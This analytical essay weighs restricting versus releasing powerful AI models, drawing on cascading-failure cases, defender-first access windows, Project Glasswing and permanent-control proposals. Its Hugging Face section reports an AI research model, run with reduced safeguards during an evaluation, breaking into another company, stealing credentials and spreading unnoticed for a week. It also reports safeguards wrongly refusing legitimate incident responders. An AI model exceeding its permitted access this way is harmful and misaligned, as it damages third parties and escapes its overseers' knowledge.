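The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. Jackson (2026) summarises the conditions in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. The parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and they are tightly coupled, so there is little spare time or capacity for people to notice an error and respond. Perrow called these accidents normal because such systems can be expected to have them sooner or later, even if they are rare.

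Jackson expects AI agents to cause normal accidents because they act quickly and companies are adding them to systems that were already complicated. The accident scenarios he cites range in cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. He considers even the largest far less severe than a national or global catastrophe, though many together could cancel much of the benefit of AI.

Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, and an accident that is bound to happen could still be centuries away. In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control found that some complex, tightly coupled organisations had very few serious accidents. Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. He found more close calls than the Berkeley researchers would have expected, but no accidental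 nuclear explosion.

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* applies similar reasoning to civilisation as a whole. Its hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. This does not require any single technology to be dangerous, unlike Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, in which some invention devastates civilisation by default.

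The argument is that companies spend less on reliability than would be best for everyone, because a company that fails can lose no more than everything it has, while its failure may also harm others who depend on it. Their spending still makes failures rarer, so engineers may keep building on a hidden weakness for years before it shows. By then, the older and simpler methods may be gone. Manheim gives the example of farms, which once needed a blacksmith and draught animals and now need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers.

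Manheim acknowledges that the hypothesis fails if engineers learn to find weaknesses in advance, if society becomes rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity, or if new technologies tend to be sturdier than the ones they replace. He also names an apparent counterexample, computer networks, which are designed to tolerate the loss of individual machines. He replies that such designs handle only the faults their designers expected.

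A claim about indefinite development is nearly impossible to test, and Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical. There is better evidence that suppliers can share a source without their customers knowing. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Research he cites found that 12% to 13% of firms' direct suppliers depended on the same companies one step further up the supply chain.

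### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

At 15:05 that day, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Within the next hour, three high-voltage lines in Ohio failed, all because the utility FirstEnergy had not kept trees away from them. FirstEnergy's computers were also failing, and the regional coordinator was relying on out-of-date data. Operators were supposed to return the grid to a safe state within 30 minutes of any loss, so that it could survive the next one, but FirstEnergy's staff did not understand what was happening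 to their system.

Just before 16:06, another line, Sammis-Star, shut down. Shepard (2003) reported in *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* that its loss triggered the cascade. About six minutes later, the north-eastern grid had broken up into separate islands.

The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. A deliberate local blackout would have been unpopular but far smaller, since customers in the whole Cleveland-Akron area were using 6,715 megawatts that day, about 11% of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost.

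The grid had passed a test that covered failures one at a time. Such a test is reasonable if a second failure is unlikely to happen before anyone can respond to the first. Untrimmed trees made several failures likely on the same hot afternoon, and the computer trouble kept the operators from responding in the time they had.

### The stolen NSA tools

In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established how the group obtained them. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. Others may have obtained NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published any, because the security company Symantec reported in 2019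 that a Chinese hacking group had been using related tools since March 2016.

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, where it encrypted files and demanded a ransom. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, according to the National Audit Office, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, largely stopped the worm within hours by registering a web address that it checked before spreading.

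Microsoft's repair could have done the same in advance. If an infected computer would otherwise infect four others, R falls to 1 once three quarters of the vulnerable machines have the repair, and any further repairs make the outbreak shrink. WannaCry spread widely because so many owners had not installed the repair, which had been available for two months.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Hackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many companies used to file their taxes. Western governments identified the hackers as Russian military intelligence. NotPetya spread using EternalBlue and passwords collected from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could give it access to patched ones on the same network. The attack targeted Ukraine but also crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among others. The White House estimated the total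 damage at $10 billion.

These attacks combined the two ways harm can grow. Two hostile governments obtained copies of an American tool, and the damage then spread through connected computers far beyond the first victims. The leak seems to have helped WannaCry spread much further, since Symantec found that earlier versions without EternalBlue had reached only a few organisations. It is less clear how much the leak contributed to NotPetya, because that program could also spread using stolen passwords and its makers had been attacking Ukraine for years.

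Copies of the leaked tool remained in circulation after both outbreaks and could still damage computers that had not been patched. In August 2018, more than a year after the leak, a variant of WannaCry stopped production at several factories of the chip maker TSMC. Staff had installed software on a new machine without scanning it for viruses. TSMC recovered within about three days.

### The CrowdStrike update

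Many systems can also fail at once without being attacked or infecting one another. The security company CrowdStrike frequently updates its software, which runs in the core of the operating system on its customers' Windows computers. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed many of those computers.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the 21 inputs one component expected and the 20 the program supplied. Tests had missed this because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program did not need to read it. When the new update required a particular value there, the program tried to read data that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

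The CrowdStrike update was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of them belonged to hospitals, airlines and other large organisations, so the disruption was far out of proportion to the number of devices.

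The computers all crashed because they had received the same file, not because one brought down another. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The failure then cascaded when airlines lost the systems they needed to assign crews and had to cancel flights. A firewall between customers would not have helped, because the fault came from a supplier they all trusted.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages and checking for crashes before sending them to more customers. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

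### Holders that fail together

Holders of a controlled technology also share suppliers. The group that reportedly used Mythos without permission got in through a contractor's environment, and Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic through other companies' business software. In 2020, intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, which makes network management software. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the intruders used it to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

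A weakness shared by all holders makes a first leak less likely than the survival formula implies, but it makes simultaneous failures far more likely. Suppose ten holders each have a 1% chance of failing per year, and a fifth of that risk comes from a supplier they all use. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is at least one in 500. If their failures were independent, it would be one in 100 billion billion.

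Which effect matters more depends on what the ten hold. If they hold a file, one leak is enough, because the other nine then have nothing left to protect. If they are laboratories holding a dangerous virus, simultaneous escapes in ten cities would be much harder to contain than one. Simultaneous failure is also worse for organisations meant to back each other up. Hospitals that all defend themselves with one hosted AI model would lose it together if its owner withdrew it, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every customer in June 2026. A single central gatekeeper would create the same risk of simultaneous failure.

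Using different suppliers makes it less likely that all the holders will fail together, but it can make a leak more likely because more people can get at the file. An owner should therefore keep the number of holders and contractors small if a leak is the main worry, and seek more variety if the main worry is losing every defence at once. Project Glasswing faces both risks, because its members are supposed to use a model to defend important software while keeping that model away from attackers.

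One escape can also make the next more likely. The Mythos group reportedly used information from an earlier leak at another company. A stolen hacking tool, or an AI model that finds software flaws, can help whoever has it break into other places that hold controlled technology, whereas a stolen centrifuge plan is of little help in stealing anything else. If each theft led to 0.3 further thefts on average, one initial theft would result in about 1.4 thefts in total, including the first. At 0.9, the total would be ten. Nobody has measured this rate for AI models, and it will presumably depend on how fast defenders repair the flaws.

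Defenders can limit the damage from a theft if they learn about it in time. The SolarWinds intruders also stole hacking tools that the security company FireEye used to test its clients' defences. FireEye announced the theft in December 2020 and published more than 300 ways to detect or block the tools. Defenders get such a warning only if the owner notices the theft and is willing to admit it.

### Why most failures stay small

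Blackouts and global worms are memorable because they are unusual. Power lines fail all the time without causing a regional blackout, and Watts stresses that systems which suffer a huge cascade have usually absorbed many shocks as large as the one that triggered it. Judging the danger from 2003, 2017 and 2024 alone would overstate it, because that sample leaves out the failures that stayed small.

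Systems also recover. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows installations were back online within five days of the faulty update, and about 99% within ten. Maersk's chairman said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days after NotPetya. These events cost billions of dollars, and failures in hospitals can kill people, but none of them came close to causing a country to collapse.

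Separation and spare capacity reduce R. Maersk could rebuild its network partly because a power cut happened to disconnect its office in Ghana before the NotPetya attack, which preserved one intact copy of essential data. Other companies can keep an offline copy on purpose. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) extends the model of interdependent networks to those that depend on each other only partly, like a hospital that draws on the grid but has its own generator. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found that if few enough nodes depend on the other network, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline.

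The models are rough guides. Watts acknowledged that random networks are not very realistic and that he lacked data on the sizes of real cascades. *The unreasonable effectiveness of tree-based theory for networks with clustering* (2010) tested a version of the theory on the structure of several real networks. The theory accurately predicted the point at which large cascades begin for Facebook and a map of the internet, but not for the other networks. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports that simulated networks of 10,000 nodes sometimes collapsed under conditions in which the theory rules out large cascades, so a calculated R of 0.9 is weak evidence of safety.

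These objections are much stronger against cascades than against escaped copies. Engineers restored the grid and the crashed computers, but nobody could recall the leaked copies of EternalBlue. It became less dangerous only as people updated their machines, which took years even though the fix was free and already available. Some technologies have no such fix ready, so a leaked method for making a dangerous virus would remain just as useful to an attacker until scientists had developed a vaccine or treatment and enough people had received it.

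## What delay is worth, and whom it delays

Even a control that is bound to fail can give other people time to prepare. Suppose a hacking tool would do $10 billion of damage a year in criminals' hands, and software makers need a year to make repairs that halve the damage. A control that keeps the tool from criminals for a year saves $10 billion if the software makers can work on repairs during that year. If it also keeps the tool from the software makers, and they can't start until it ends, the control saves $10 billion in the first year but adds $5 billion of damage in the second. With a virus that could kill millions in a single release, a year's delay is worth far more if a vaccine is ready at the end of it.

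### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer, the time between when experts foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes common, is useful only if it is long enough to build defences. If the buffer is two years and defences take two and a half years to build, society is exposed for six months. Delaying the spread by six months would close the gap, and so would foreseeing the danger six months earlier.

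Toner approves of limited delay, such as the current practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. She also wants better forecasts of specific capabilities, to give earlier warning, and she praises AI companies for testing how much their models help people make biological weapons.

A warning keeps nothing from defenders, but it can come too early. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, and cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. In the mid-2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices with only the internet. The warning may still have been right, since a useful warning has to come before the danger. But a government that hears several early alarms may stop paying for defences.

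Many of the defences Toner suggests do not involve AI. They include teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about AI-driven attacks, planning how to recover from them, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these as a sketch, because she is not an expert in computer security or biology. A government can buy masks within months, whereas researchers have tried for decades to develop a universal flu vaccine without success, so a buffer of a year or two is long enough for some of these defences and much too short for others.

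Toner admits that very fast progress could make the buffer too short. If several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". There would also be almost no buffer if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, because nobody could withdraw those models. She limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that society could adapt in time to AI systems that escape human control.

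### Who is delayed most

A control rarely delays everyone equally, though Toner's buffer has a single end date. In a July 2026 preprint that he has since revised, Commey models AI release and distinguishes between the groups involved. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal a withheld model, distil it or find a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are scattered across many organisations and include the volunteers who maintain free software.

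At the illustrative rates in Commey's baseline, a sophisticated adversary has a 61% chance of finding an adequate substitute within a year of restriction, and a defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the model on the first day would raise both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversary and 50 for the defender. Restriction therefore delays the defender more than the adversary.

Publication instead helps adversaries more if defenders find substitutes faster. With a rate of 0.2 a year for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication would add 82 percentage points to the adversary's chance after a year and 22 to the defender's. Publication can also help adversaries more if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model, and publication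 helps adversaries slightly more.

Commey lists six quantities that his model needs and that nobody has measured, including how long each group takes to find a substitute and how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work. The model is useful mainly because it separates questions that people tend to treat as one. A company that claims its restriction gains time should be able to name the group it delays and estimate for how long.

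### The length of a defender-first window

A defender-first window is meant to keep restriction from holding back defenders, but it works only if the chosen defenders finish their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let m be the defenders' deployment rate, s the rate at which adversaries find a substitute and t the length of the window in years. If both rates are constant and the two processes are independent, the chance of success is

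m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t))

The first part is the chance that the defender finishes before the adversary if the window never closes. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes within the window. The formula comes from adding up, over every moment u in the window, the defender's finishing rate m times the chance e^(−(m+s)u) that neither has finished by then.

The table compares two cases. In the first, which uses Commey's baseline rates, defenders take about five months on average and adversaries about a year. In the second, defenders take two years and adversaries three months.

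| Length of window | m = 2.5, s = 0.95 | m = 0.5, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 7.5% |
| 6 months | 60% | 9.9% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 11% |

A one-year window therefore succeeds about 70% of the time in the first case and 11% in the second. A longer window would hardly help in either case, because after a year the adversary has usually found a substitute or the defender has already finished. Speeding up the defenders helps more. In the second case, doubling their rate to m = 1 raises the chance of success within a year from 11% to 20%. Commey recommends ending a window when defenders reach milestones, such as tested patches for the most important software, instead of on a fixed date.

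The formula covers one typical deployment and leaves out faulty repairs and leaks from the chosen defenders. Leaving out leaks is a serious omission if outsiders really got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. If leaks let adversaries in at an extra rate of 1 a year, s in the first case rises from 0.95 to 1.95, and the chance that a one-year window succeeds falls from 70% to 56%.

### Why restriction can still be better

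Opportunistic attackers are the main reason to keep a model restricted even when capable adversaries can get around the restriction. A foreign intelligence service may gain little from publication because it could have stolen the model anyway. Thousands of petty criminals, however, have few other ways to get a comparable model, so publication would give them nearly all of its power at once.

Publication is also irreversible, so a developer unsure how dangerous a model is has a reason to wait, even if its best guess favours release. Commey represents this as a one-time loss from publishing. He also allows for lasting losses under restriction, for example if a break-in or political pressure cuts off a service everyone depends on.

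At Commey's baseline values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, followed closely by publishing the weights at once with safeguards. Permanent control comes third, and publishing with minimal restrictions comes last. The defenders' head start hardly improves after the first year, but waiting longer also postpones opportunistic misuse and the irreversible step of publishing the weights. The model allows windows of up to two years, and Commey warns against reading the result as a recommendation.

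He then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%. Permanent control was best in only 2.5% of the combinations where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% of those where it was in the highest quarter. These shares depend on the input ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities that a policy is right. Widening the ranges raised permanent control's share to 32.3%, and narrowing them lowered it to 7.7%.

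The company deciding whether to restrict or publish a model also has a commercial interest in the choice. Restricting the model protects subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer, while publishing it can win customers from a competitor and leave other people to bear the harm from misuse. The company's preference is therefore weak evidence about which policy is best for society.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

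In July 2026 a restriction worked against defenders during a live attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system broke into the company. The attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software for processing it, which let the attacker run its own code on one of the company's machines. It then collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had tampered with the models the public downloads.

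On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from an evaluation of its own models. Commey, citing OpenAI's later investigation, attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that the company was running with reduced safeguards. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened.

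Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. Its staff wanted AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the attacker had done. They first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did not name the providers, but Forlini and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identify the models as Anthropic's.

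The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the days such work usually takes. Running it locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. According to Fortune (2026), this part of the disclosure attracted even more attention than the attack.

The episode fits Commey's worry, since a usage policy stopped the defender and none restrained the attacker. But it is a single case, and nobody has compared how well different models would have done the analysis. The attacker was also running inside a leading AI company on a model the public could not use, rather than getting around a restriction, so publishing that model would not obviously have prevented the attack. And the defender was stopped because a filter misclassified its purpose, which a company can fix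 without publishing its best model.

Hugging Face did not blame safeguards as such, but advised other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens. Commey adds another option, an emergency mode in which a provider lifts the filters for responders it has already identified and records what they do. By May, Anthropic had started a similar programme, which exempts approved security professionals from some safeguards. Such exemptions help only organisations that arrange them in advance.

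Hugging Face also had advantages that many defenders lack, including its own hardware and people who knew how to use a large open model. A small hospital that met the same refusal might have had no alternative, and the delay could have lasted until someone else came to help.

### What Project Glasswing has repaired

Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, is the best-documented case so far of defenders getting access first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, shows that after the first month most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

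Anthropic also used Mythos to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Anyone may read and reuse the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain it. Outside firms check many of the findings before Anthropic reports them to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals for reported and patched flaws on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) published new totals on 2 November.

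| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by AI, mostly unchecked | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers doubled the share of reported flaws they had patched, but the number still unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Anthropic calls human checking the slowest step before disclosure, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly.

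Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks on average to patch. Maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average presumably covers only those 75. It therefore probably understates how long patching takes, just as a study that counts only leaked secrets would understate how long secrets last.

Including the unpatched flaws gives a much lower patching speed. In the 164 days between the two counts, maintainers patched 532 more flaws, while about 3,000 were waiting on average. That is about 0.4 patches per waiting flaw per year, or a mean wait of two and a half years. If this were the defenders' rate m, and adversaries found substitutes at Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, a one-year window would succeed only 22% of the time.

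This is a rough calculation, and the true rate for important flaws is probably higher. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of them will be wrong, and maintainers may decide that others are not worth fixing. By May, maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws, compared with 6% of all flaws. Anthropic also misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce. But a patch protects people only once they install it, as the WannaCry attack showed. Anthropic does not measure installation, and nobody else seems to have published a figure for Glasswing.

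Outside experts have questioned the totals too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed list of findings in the project's fifth month. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the list marked only 202 as fixed. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about such flaws, but anyone can repeat his counts. Anthropic has since corrected some of its figures. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three totals fell in November, largely because the company had found many duplicate reports.

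The security expert Bruce Schneier is more sceptical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, controlled access gave defenders almost no head start, because attackers already had an adequate substitute. There is good evidence that Mythos is better, however. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos as it had found in an earlier version of the browser with Claude Opus 4.6, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. But attackers may not need the best model. Other people found some of the same flaws independently, and Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched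 before Anthropic reported them.

Companies that repair their own code can work much faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, without needing Mythos. For open-source software, then, more people to check and fix flaws might help more than access to a stronger model.

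The window for repairing software may already be closing. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate from the AI Security Institute that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap held for Mythos, an open model would match it between early August and early November. Anthropic expected many companies to have similar models soon. As of May, it planned to release such models to the public once it had developed much stronger safeguards, so the end of the window depended on those safeguards and not on how much software anyone had repaired.

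### OpenAI's Astra and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

OpenAI restricted only part of a model. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that just a small group of "alpha testers" would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Other customers can use the model for different work. Forlini reports that the test group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI plans to admit more organisations through its Daybreak Blue programme once it is confident that Astra helps defenders without helping attackers too much.

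This kind of restriction depends on the model recognising a dangerous request. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate cyber requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still complied with about one in twelve. Defenders would learn more from the share of legitimate requests it refuses, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on this test and be useless to an organisation in Hugging Face's position. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra might be too cautious.

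There is also no public count of what Astra's testers have repaired. OpenAI found two previously unknown flaws during its own tests and was reporting them to the maintainers. The company considers defensive security sales an important source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to widen access as well as a safety reason to limit it.

The US government's contribution is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and decides which need attention first. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced the launch in July, promising to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". The White House reported that Gold Eagle had begun receiving reports of flaws but gave no figures for repairs.

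In August the Treasury and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, introduced software to check incoming reports and remove duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). This could save maintainers a lot of time, given how many duplicates Anthropic found in its own reports, but someone must still write and install each patch. Participation is also voluntary, as National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains, so a company may leave a reported flaw open. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government's promises were overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

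Glasswing, Astra's testers and Gold Eagle all improve how flaws are found and reported. Installing the repairs is still mostly left to the thousands of organisations that need them. To learn whether a window of controlled access works, somebody would have to record when each important flaw was found, when a repair came out and how many users had installed it by the time attackers could find the flaw themselves.

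### Inputs that stay scarce after the model spreads

A model rarely does the harm by itself, so Sytsma would use the delay to put controls on the other things an attacker needs. These controls work the same way whether the attacker used a stolen model, an open one or a textbook.

DNA is the usual example. Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence, as the horsepox researchers did, normally orders pieces of DNA from a company, which can compare the order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The customer may learn every step of the work from an AI model but still needs the material. Toner includes this kind of screening among the measures to expand while the buffer lasts.

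Screening has to cover nearly the whole market, because an attacker can go to any company that doesn't check its orders. A customer can also split an order among several suppliers, and laboratories can buy machines that make short pieces of DNA themselves. As those machines get cheaper and better, control over the DNA supply may weaken, much as control over AI models has weakened as their cost has fallen, though probably more slowly. AI can also help attackers disguise an order. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that AI-redesigned versions of toxin genes had got past screening software, and that an update then caught most of them.

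A government can also weaken such a rule itself. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for researchers with federal funding to buy DNA only from companies that screen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that May he told officials to revise or replace the screening rules the order had produced.

Hacking has no equivalent of a DNA order, because an attacker who already has the model and a computer needs to buy little else. The closest substitute is to strengthen the defences around the target. Anthropic advises organisations to require a second proof of identity at login, tighten the default settings on their networks and keep detailed logs. These measures help even if nobody has patched the flaw an attacker uses. Defenders can sometimes also block the last step of an attack. One bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos to detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer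 after a thief had taken over a customer's e-mail account.

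## What permanent control would require

Time to prepare helps little against a danger that no preparation can reduce. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, such as passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Anyone could have destroyed a city with things from a hardware shop. Other physicists would soon have found the method, and no government could have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries.

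Bostrom calls this thought experiment "easy nukes". Nobody could have known how hard a nuclear bomb would be to make before doing the physics, so he thinks the world was lucky it turned out to be hard. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology.

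He hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. In the default condition, governments cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly all of them from doing something illegal. States have no reliable way to solve their most serious common problems. Human motives vary so much that at least a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

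The hypothesis also covers dangers other than easily made weapons. A technology might give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, or lead millions of people to each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. Bostrom's remedy for these dangers is global governance strong enough to restrain everyone. For easily made weapons, his remedy is preventive policing that would catch almost everyone who tried to use one. This would replace access control, because the police would assume that anyone could get the weapon and would try to stop people from using it.

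### How good the policing would have to be

Suppose one in a million of the world's eight billion people would try once to release a deadly virus, and a single release would cause a catastrophe. For a 90% chance that all 8,000 attempts fail, the police would need a 99.9987% chance of stopping each one. Halving the number of attackers, perhaps through better mental health care, would only lower the requirement to 99.9974%. Bostrom therefore doubts that changing people's motives could be enough by itself. Easy nukes would leave slightly more room for error because each bomb destroys only one city, but police who stopped 90% of 8,000 attempts would still let 800 bombs go off.

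Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officials review anything that seems suspicious. He calls the device the "freedom tag", an Orwellian name meant to remind readers how governments could abuse it. Even without abuse, false alarms would be a serious problem. If the system wrongly flagged each person once every ten years, officials would have to deal with about 2.2 million false alarms a day.

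Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. He also says that the hypothesis gives only one reason for surveillance and world government, which other reasons might outweigh. One of these is that a government with such powers could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. If the chance of this were 0.1% a year, it would add up to nearly 10% over a century and keep growing for as long as the control lasted.

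### Three levers for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a much narrower proposal, to keep AI that could help build biological weapons or attack infrastructure away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It would use deterrence to deal with rival great powers. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, others could threaten to sabotage its project.

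Their plan for rogue actors has three measures. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers, as governments do with uranium. Information security means protecting model weights. Safeguards detect and block malicious requests, much as DNA companies refuse orders for known pathogens. The table lists these measures alongside other proposals for permanent control and shows which premise of the argument against lasting control each one targets.

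| Measure | Premise it tries to defeat | What would have to stay true |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | Secrets leak or thieves take them | Every holder of the weights stays secure |
| Safeguards in the model | What gets out is enough to use | Nobody can trick the safeguards or strip them from a copy |
| Chip tracking | Others reproduce the technology at falling cost | Dangerous models keep needing chips that governments can find |
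| Stopping development | Secrets leak, and others reproduce the technology | No government cheats, and research does not make secret projects cheap |
| Preventive policing | One failure can do great harm | Police stop nearly every attempt |
| Guarantees, norms and bargains | Others reproduce the technology | The reasons for restraint outlast the leaders who agreed to it |

The controls depend on each other, because an attacker can use whichever route to a model is left open. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that much of the work would never be finished. Adding a location feature to a chip is a well-defined engineering task, but checking that owners have scrapped their old chips, or that no employee will leak a model out of conviction, requires constant attention from people who may lose interest after a few years without an incident.

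### Stopping development

If nobody builds a dangerous model, there are no weights to leak. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, set out what governments would need to stop development worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that favours a halt. They rate the readiness of 35 measures. Fifteen of these, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and shutting down chip factories, need no new technology. Another 12 need significant work. The remaining eight, including reliable location tracking built into chips and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes, have no working prototypes.

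One plan from Barnett and colleagues is to stop making advanced AI chips. A few dozen factories make them, and rival states could easily check whether a factory had closed. Barnett and colleagues think this might delay dangerous AI by decades if it began early enough. They expected the stock of AI computing power to grow a hundredfold by 2030, so the plan becomes less effective the longer governments wait. *A Narrow Path*, another proposal they assess, would prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for two decades. Even some advocates of a halt are therefore asking for a long delay rather than permanent control.

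A limit on computing power would also weaken as methods improved. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 33,000 in ten years, and a model that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about three. Progress would probably slow during a halt, because researchers could no longer run the largest experiments. If the halving time rose to four years, the same model would still need about 18,000 chips after ten years, which would be much harder to hide.

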